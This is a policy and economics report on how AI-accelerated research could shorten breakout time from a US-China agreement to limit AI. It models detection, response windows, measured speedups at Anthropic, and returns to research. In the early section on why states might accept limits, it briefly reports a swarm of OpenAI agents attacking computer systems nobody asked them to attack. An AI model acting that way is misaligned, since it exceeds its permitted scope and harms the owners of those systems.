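# How AI-accelerated research could shorten breakout from an international AI agreement

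## Breakout time and the two stages of a hidden violation

In arms control, a state breaks out of an agreement when it breaches the limits and rushes to build what the agreement forbids. Its breakout time is how long this takes. Researchers have begun to apply this measure to a hypothetical agreement among states, centred on the United States and China, to limit how capable AI systems become or how fast they improve. Such an agreement would be of little use if a party could cheat and win before anyone reacted. This is a greater worry with AI because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so a state that secretly trained a better model could use it to help develop the next one.

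### Why states might accept a limit

Governments would give up progress in such a valuable technology mainly because they fear its makers will lose control of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. They add that governments already impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, shares some of this fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them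 to attack. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

A country gains little by stopping alone, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead. A government that wants to slow down therefore needs its rival to slow down too, and needs a way to know that it has. The central problem, according to Wagman (2026) in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is that restraint makes sense only for a side that is confident the other is also holding back. This is why there is interest in verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it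 as the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, suggest that such tools could widen the range of what the two countries can agree on.

The bargain may not really be on offer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and asks for speed limits instead. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks mutual monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to let inspectors in. The more AI speeds up its own research, the more a lead is worth. This makes an agreement more urgent, but it also makes it more tempting to refuse one, or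 to sign and cheat.

### A halt and a rising ceiling

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published the stricter of the two most detailed proposals in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure a run's size, and would monitor runs above 10^22. This limit is low; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Without that ban, the limit on training runs would become less effective over time, because the number of operations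 needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. The halt to AI development could last decades.

The other proposal, Plan A, lets AI keep improving. It comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a year-by-year scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act. Instead, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, explains how the deal would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. Both then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the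 same rate, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and hold off superintelligence until 2040. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo added that, as a safeguard, the data centres built under the deal get destroyed if it collapses, so that nobody restarts the race with ten or a hundred times the computing power. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

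### Breakout, detection and response

Either plan fails if one party can pull decisively ahead before the others find out and do something about it. Whether that can happen depends on three lengths of time. *Breakout time* runs from the start of a violation to a capability lead that the other parties can no longer answer. *Detection time* runs from the start of the violation to its discovery by another party. *Response time* runs from that discovery to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. The agreement holds only if

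detection time + response time < breakout time.

The *response window* is breakout time minus response time. A violation must be discovered within this window for the response to work. If a cheater needs two years to break out and the other parties need six months to respond, inspectors have eighteen months to discover the violation.

Breakout time is a measure from nuclear arms control, where it usually means how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, credits Baker's earlier work with drawing on nuclear verification for AI treaties and stressing quick detection.

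None of the three quantities is as precise as the inequality suggests. Response time, for example, includes both choosing a response and waiting for it to work. Scher and colleagues have the coalition start with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project if necessary. In Gan's model, the wronged party restarts its own development. These responses all take time to work, and governments must first agree on what the evidence shows. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States asked for seven, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An ambiguous record from a data centre could cause a similar dispute, which would lengthen the response time.

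The end point of breakout is even harder to define. A bomb either exists or doesn't, but it is unclear when a lead in AI becomes too large for others to answer. If a follower cheats, Gan treats breakout as complete when the follower reaches the level at which the leader has paused. If the leader cheats, Gan assumes that twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive. These choices are reasonable for a model, but nobody has observed a lead of this kind, so any figure for AI breakout time includes a guess about when catching up becomes impossible.

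### From the first gain to a decisive lead

Breakout time can be divided into two stages. The first runs from the start of the violation to a first capability gain. During this stage, the violator collects chips, gets them running where inspectors do not look, and trains a model more capable than the agreement allows. The second runs from that gain to a lead large enough to matter.

Much of the first stage is physical work. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve. A builder who also had to hide the site would presumably need longer. An agreement can lengthen this stage by removing the hardware a cheater would start with. Scher and colleagues consider the extreme version, in which states decommission existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, so that a cheater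 might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decide against it because they want to keep today's AI in use, and they concede that breakout time could be too short if the chips remain. They rely on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules to compensate for that risk.

The second stage is research, which involves thinking of improvements, coding them, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, speeds up this stage. The model from the first stage helps build its successor, and if the successor is a better researcher, later work goes faster still.

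The British mathematician I. J. Good set out this idea in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Much of the modern dispute is about whether the machines' abilities would grow faster than this difficulty. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project that went through such an explosion ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all of them.

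A similar argument applies to treaties. Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they want the halt in place before anyone builds systems that can automate the field. Kokotajlo's first principle for Plan A is to buy time, by which he means avoiding intelligence explosions. This version of the argument rests on a much weaker assumption than Good's, which was a machine that beats everyone at everything. To shorten a breakout, a model only has to be useful at AI research, and it can speed up human researchers long before it replaces them.

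There may therefore be no first stage if the parties already have models that can do research when the agreement begins. A violator could immediately run one of them on hidden chips. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as controlling training, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for missing hardware. The halt they propose preserves the first stage only if it begins before such an AI exists.

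Plan A deliberately gives up most of that stage. During its pause, companies in several countries have AI at the level of top experts. The plan keeps those models in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, but a government determined to cheat might obtain one another way or train its own. The main protection is then the shortage of hidden chips, which the AI Futures Project estimates would delay a cheater by more than a decade. An agreement signed today would fall somewhere between the two cases. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, part of the first stage is gone. How much depends on the size of the speed-up, which researchers are still trying to measure.

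### A worked example

Suppose a violator needs 24 months to break out, six for the first stage and 18 for the second. Inspectors take 12 months to discover the project, and the other governments take six more to make a countermeasure work. The countermeasure takes effect in month 18, six months before breakout, and the agreement holds.

If automation doubles the average pace of the second stage, that stage takes nine months instead of 18, and breakout takes 15 months in total. Inspectors and governments perform as well as before, but the countermeasure still takes effect in month 18, three months too late. The table shows these two cases and a third, in which the violator starts with a model that can already do research. All figures are in months.

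| Case | First stage | Second stage | Breakout time | Response window | Discovery in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 6 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 months to spare |
| Second stage twice as fast | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 3 months too late |
| Twice as fast, no first stage | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 months too late |

If automation multiplies the average pace of the second stage by *s*, breakout takes 6 + 18/*s* months. When *s* is 1.5, breakout takes 18 months, which is as long as discovery and response take, so a 50% average speedup over the whole second stage is enough to eliminate the margin.

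The response window also shrinks faster than breakout time. Between the first row and the second, breakout time falls by three eighths while the window falls by half, because the six months of response are subtracted from both. In the second case, a timely response would require inspectors to find the project within nine months or governments to act within three. AI may help inspectors find it sooner. Daley expects better AI analysis to catch more violations, though it would also reveal more of each side's secrets and so make states warier of letting inspectors in. It is less clear how AI would shorten the six months of response, much of which governments would spend persuading each other to act.

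## How much AI speeds up AI research today

A violator that starts with a capable model gains whatever that model adds to AI research. Published estimates of this effect range from a 19 percent slowdown to a 52-fold speedup, largely because researchers use the same name for different measurements. The *share of code* that AI writes is the easiest to count. The *speed of individual tasks* is how much sooner someone finishes one job with AI than without it. The *output of a research team* also depends on the work between those jobs, such as choosing experiments and checking results. The *pace of capability progress* is how fast the models themselves improve, and it depends on computing power as well as people. Breakout time depends on this last measure, which can change little even when the others show large effects.

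### Code and individual tasks

As of May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how AI is speeding up its own development, adds that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Google's chief executive put the AI-written share of the company's new code at 75 percent, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. These shares don't measure speed, because engineers still spend time instructing the model and checking what it wrote. Anthropic concedes that even the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since the measure counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

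Controlled trials measure speed directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. A much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, found an average productivity gain of 26 percent. Most of that gain went to junior developers, as *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence.

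METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true gain is larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR is now redesigning the experiment. The latest controlled results are therefore a weak lower bound on the speedup from the tools of late 2025. They also come from open-source programmers, whose work differs from that of researchers at a leading AI company.

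Anthropic's internal tests are closer to AI research. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. They do show that the models are improving quickly at a task with a fixed goal and a clear score.

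In a more open-ended test, Anthropic had AI agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

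Choosing a research direction is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to go off course and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

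### From faster tasks to a faster team

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a team's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, with *p* measured as a share of the time the work used to take. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold, a job that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with eight hours for the part that AI speeds up and 20 for the rest. The team works about 3.6 times as fast. The table gives the overall speedup for other values.

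| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI makes 80 percent of a team's work ten times faster, the team as a whole works 3.6 times faster. Speeding up those same tasks another tenfold raises the overall gain only to 4.8 times, while extending the original tenfold speedup to 95 percent of the work raises it to 6.9. We can therefore infer little about a whole team's speed from a 52-fold gain on one kind of task, and it matters a great deal whether AI learns to choose experiments as well as run them.

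Anthropic's staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Other companies have the same problem. *Vibe Coding* describes data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than the gains.

Amdahl's law assumes that a team always needs the same mix of work, but researchers do more of whatever becomes quicker to do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this to estimate the team-level gain from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the mix of work were fixed, code output could at most double, because even with instant coding the researcher could only do twice as much of the other work. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work. In the standard economic model that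 Kwa starts from, a researcher's output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 times the output when half of the work is done eight times faster.

AI may also write longer code for the same result, and people may use it to write things that were barely worth having. METR (2026) has started asking developers about speed and value separately for reasons like these. After allowing for these problems, Kwa estimates about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

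Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the claim is very unlikely to be true if taken literally, meaning that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything, including meetings, at four times the speed. METR (2026) similarly considered a survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Self-reports can even be wrong about the direction of the effect, as they were for developers in METR's first trial.

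### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A research team that works 2.8 times as fast speeds up its models' improvement by less than that, because it must test its ideas and the tests use compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research is proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speed would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and a team would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. In April 2026 Anthropic put its overall speedup "well short of" a doubling.

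METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on the pace of capability progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and kept a small team inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

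The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

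It is less certain how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current gain. If 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration is due to AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. New training methods can also produce a burst of progress without any automation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

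The estimate also depends on the data used. Reasonable alternative analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the result to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models, by contrast, strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and was otherwise steady, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

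Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to trust its judgement on the 80 percent figure.

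Still, Anthropic's own numbers are close to METR's. In an August report, the company publicly described its speedup from AI as less than twofold. In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic's best guess was only slightly under twofold, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rough doubling is therefore the best estimate for this one company, though a much smaller gain remains possible.

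Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that such a doubling implies a far larger gain for researchers. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace; Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better methods, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. Since ideas get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, the gain needed by now may be around tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

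That is far from Kwa's figure of 2.5, which covers the second quarter of the year, before the latest models, and leaves out help with work other than coding. The two calculations also use different assumptions about how labour turns into progress. Nobody has a reliable figure for team output, even at the company outsiders have studied most closely.

METR's range for the pace of progress is wide enough to change the outcome of the worked example in the previous section, where inspectors discovered a covert project in month 12 and a response took six months, ending in month 18. If the second stage is 1.3 times as fast, breakout takes about 20 months, and the response ends nearly two months before it. At 1.9 times, breakout takes 15.5 months, and the response ends two and a half months too late. At three times, breakout takes 12 months, and the response ends six months too late.

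### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that the participants often talked past each other because they understood how research works differently.

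In one scenario, AI takes over more and more of the work, the productivity gain grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and the remaining bottlenecks soon disappear. In another, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the process, and capabilities level off. Some participants expected Amdahl's law to dominate, with the tasks AI cannot do limiting the speed of overall progress. Others thought researchers would keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case progress might be very fast but people would remain central to it.

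People who hold any of these views can explain away evidence that doesn't fit. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the rest will follow. Those who expect slow progress reply that those tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, so automating them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

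METR's findings can also be read in two ways. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". An optimist about automation will expect AI to take over those parts next, while a sceptic will expect them to limit further gains. The doubling is consistent with both views, since Amdahl's law allows large gains before the unautomated parts limit the overall speedup.

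The new evidence has changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The evidence now makes it hard to argue that AI tools make no real difference to the pace of AI progress. However, a single measurement of the current pace cannot show whether the gains will compound.

Toner and colleagues also complain that evidence about automation inside AI companies depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to release. A covert project would release nothing, so other governments would have to guess its speed from that of companies like Anthropic, which have far more chips than a hidden project would probably have.

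### What a covert project would inherit

The model is the easiest part to transfer to a hidden cluster, where a copy can do the same work as the original, given enough chips to run it. The tools around it, such as the software that lets agents run experiments and review each other's code, are also easy to copy. Know-how is harder to transfer. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at leading companies get more from AI partly because they built the models and know which tasks suit them. A government that secretly enlisted staff from its own leading company would get the model, the tools and the know-how, while a government that stole a rival's model would have to learn how to use it well.

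A secret project would probably have a small staff, since every additional person could leak. AI makes a small staff less of a handicap, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. But people at Anthropic still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, and METR found that they remain essential to the most important parts of training. A small team could have plenty of AI help with coding but too few people with good judgement about what to try.

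The loss of user data might matter less. A hidden project couldn't learn where its models fail from the ordinary use of many customers, as a company can. But Toner and colleagues point out that AI developers are unusually well placed to collect data on AI research because they do it themselves. A covert project could also collect this data and use it to train AI systems that are better at AI research. It might later struggle to turn those systems into a military or economic advantage. The workshop participants disagreed about how readily skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

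Compute is the most serious shortage. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a hidden project with equally good staff but only a tenth of a leading lab's compute would, without AI help, do research at about 35 percent of the lab's unaided speed. If AI makes its researchers 2.8 times as fast, the project reaches about 63 percent, which is still slower than the lab was before it had any AI. To match the unaided lab, its researchers would have to work about 6.6 times as fast. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the project would be about a quarter faster than the unaided lab, so the disagreement between Kwa and Cotra matters a great deal for breakout time. The true speed would probably be lower in each case, because the hidden project would have to run its AI researchers on the same scarce chips that it needs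 for their experiments.

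## When research gains compound and when they fade

The rough doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic may be a one-off gain, after which models keep improving about twice as fast as before. But if each better model speeds up work on its successor, a cycle called the research feedback loop, the pace will keep rising. The loop can speed up or fade, depending on whether AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

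### The growth law

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and it can describe this loop. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a fixed amount of compute. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, or train a model that would previously have needed twice as many chips. Let R be research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software. Then

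growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage per month or year, like an interest rate, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well parallel research effort adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, progress from the same amount of research slows by a factor of 2^β.

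When people do the research, R depends on how many of them a lab can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

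The loop therefore speeds up on fixed hardware if λ is larger than β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β, the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

### A loop that speeds up and a loop that fades

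If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.28, r is about 2.1. When software efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, while harder ideas slow it by a factor of 1.2. Overall, progress is 1.25 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.8 times as long. If β is 0.92 instead, r is about 0.65. The workforce grows just as much, but harder ideas slow progress by a factor of 1.9, so the next doubling takes 1.25 times as long.

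The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. All figures are in months.

| Doubling | r ≈ 2.1: this doubling | r ≈ 2.1: total so far | r ≈ 0.65: this doubling | r ≈ 0.65: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 3rd | 1.9 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| 6th | 1.0 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 33.8 |
| 10th | 0.4 | 13.4 | 22.4 | 99.8 |

Six doublings at a steady three months each would take 18 months, the length of the second stage in the first section's worked example. Suppose a covert project needs those six doublings to break out, after six months of preparation. If r is about 2.1, it breaks out after 17 months, and a countermeasure that takes effect in month 18 is a month too late. If r is about 0.65, breakout takes about 40 months, and the same countermeasure takes effect 22 months before it. An observer could not tell the two projects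 apart until the first doubling was complete.

Research still goes faster with a fading loop than with no loop. With β at 0.92 and a fixed human staff, each doubling would take 1.9 times as long as the last, compared with 1.25 times in the fading loop. AI therefore still helps a violator when r is below 1, but its help cannot keep up with the growing difficulty of the work.

The equation stops being believable in the accelerating case, where doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 15 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this is impossible, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches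 physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the earlier period, when some tasks still need people. It distinguishes efficiency gains, which provide more AI work per chip, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. As with Amdahl's law, the tasks that still need people limit how much research speeds up when AI does the other tasks more efficiently. A violator whose models became more efficient but no better at choosing experiments would therefore gain less than the simple growth law suggests.

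According to Chan and colleagues, AI progress would not yet keep accelerating without more people or chips, although they think newer systems are probably getting close to that point. They draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which shows how shortages of human labour or compute can weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A covert project that started with today's models would work faster, but its gains might therefore not yet sustain themselves.

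### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast research input grew. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field and took software progress from existing estimates. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which the loop fades.

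Paper counts are a poor measure of the work behind a language model. A count of language papers misses work from other fields, such as Ho and Whitfill's example of residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes much to computer vision. It also misses much of the work inside companies that train models without publishing. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

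They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending and staff since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They put the annual growth rate of efficiency at 1.1, of compute spending at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85, all in natural logarithms. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight because it accounts for roughly that share of research spending. Research input then grows at about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, which is just below the threshold. The estimate for language models from paper counts was well above it.

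The historical estimates may be too high for a project on fixed hardware, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute stopped growing, as it would in a hidden cluster.

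Other errors make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out better tools and improvements made after a model's initial training. University researchers also contribute ideas, and their numbers have probably grown more slowly than those of company researchers, so counting them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise r. The estimates also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinite copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would have had little effect on the world.

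This evidence makes a value above 1 plausible for a well-equipped lab but does not establish it. Most of the calculations rely on the same few datasets. The equation comes from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly the loop would speed up if these estimates held after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months.

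Most of this acceleration comes late. In the first 12 months of the same calculation, the lab makes only about as much progress as it would have made in 17 months at the old pace. An outside observer could watch for most of that year and see little beyond the progress expected in a good year.

The ratio r determines whether the loop speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly, and that difference is even harder to estimate from existing data than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers get in each other's way. If λ is instead 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and r stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 89 percent as long as the one before. A tenfold acceleration then takes about three years and some 20 doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency that may not be physically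 possible.

Chan and colleagues assume that research starts at today's pace. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, the pace might jump immediately, before any compounding. A fivefold jump would cut the time for each doubling to a fifth, and the 17 months to about three and a half.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) include such a jump in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ran a simulation many times, varying the initial speedup, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly total from better software and more hardware combined, although in the simulation all of it comes from software.

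These percentages are based on guesses about the inputs. For instance, the researchers estimated the limits by interviewing people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. One of the researchers later agreed with critics that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

### The objection that experiments need compute

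Because researchers need compute to test their ideas, a million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Planning their experiments better would help only up to a point. After that, as the easy ideas ran out, each new one would take more experiments, and progress would slow.

The argument becomes precise with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs. Let K be compute for experiments, L the labour of human and AI researchers, and Y the research output they produce together:

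Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

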